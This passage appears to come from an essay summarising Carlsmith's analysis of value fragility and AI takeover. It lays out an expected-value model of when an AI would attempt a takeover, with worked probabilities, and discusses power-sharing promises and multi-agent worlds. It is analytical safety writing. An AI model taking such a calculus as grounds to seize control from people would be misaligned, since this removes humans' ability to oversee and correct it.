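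Value fragility also has exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied with a future full of them. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might accept a future of paperclips or bare rock. And if an agent cares somewhat about what others want, its ideal future may also be fairly good for them.

Whether an AI would try to take over also depends on things like its chance of success and how much it objects to the necessary steps. As a simplification, suppose it has no objection to the steps themselves, and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a world that people continue to run at N. Trying then has a higher expected value than not trying if the chance of success is greater than N.

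If takeover is extremely easy, the argument that an AI would attempt it hardly depends on value fragility. An AI that was 99.9 per cent sure of success would gain by trying even if it valued the human-run world at 0.99. If it had many possible methods, it could probably also find one it didn't object to. Carlsmith notes that the argument applies even to an AI with very good values, unless those values include an objection to taking over.

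Fragility matters more if takeover is difficult, because the AI may dislike the future that people would create. If it values that future at only 0.05, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough to make takeover worth attempting. People could reduce this incentive by credibly promising to share power or to respect some of what the AI wants. If this raised the value to 0.5, the AI would need a better than even chance of success. An AI that mainly cared about completing its present task might also have little interest in the distant future.

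### Whether many competing agents would help

Grace's race could take place in a world with many AI systems. Carlsmith had not found a convincing argument for the common assumption that such a world is safer for people than one run by a single AI, even if none of the systems has exactly their values. The systems might divide up the world's resources, with one making paperclips, another staples and another drawing pins. Someone who cares about none of these would gain nothing from the variety. The systems might also bargain until they behaved like a single agent with combined values, though he thought this prediction needed its own evidence.

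Competition might keep each system from fully achieving its goals. A system that could achieve only 90 per cent of them might never reach the extremes where its values and ours diverge. Carlsmith had trouble thinking of a convincing example, since a system with competitors still chooses the best option available to it. He thought it worth exploring whether agents that constantly have to deal with one another would produce something healthier than a set of separate territories, but he didn't see why the result would be better for someone whose values none of them shared.

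One commenter suggested that agents might come to value one another's autonomy and want each to control its own part of the future. Values like these wouldn't be fragile, though the commenter was unsure whether agents would keep them after long reflection.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith pointed out that the argument from extremal Goodhart isn't limited to AI, so it should also apply between people, whose values differ too. Some of his friends would accept a future that repeated one perfect experience, or one in which people lived in pleasant illusions, although Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy all value. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self.

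Carlsmith doubts that the argument should be taken that far, and thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips. If differences between people matter less than the argument implies, some differences between people and AI systems may matter less too. But history provides little direct evidence, because nobody has had the power to rearrange the whole world to suit their values.
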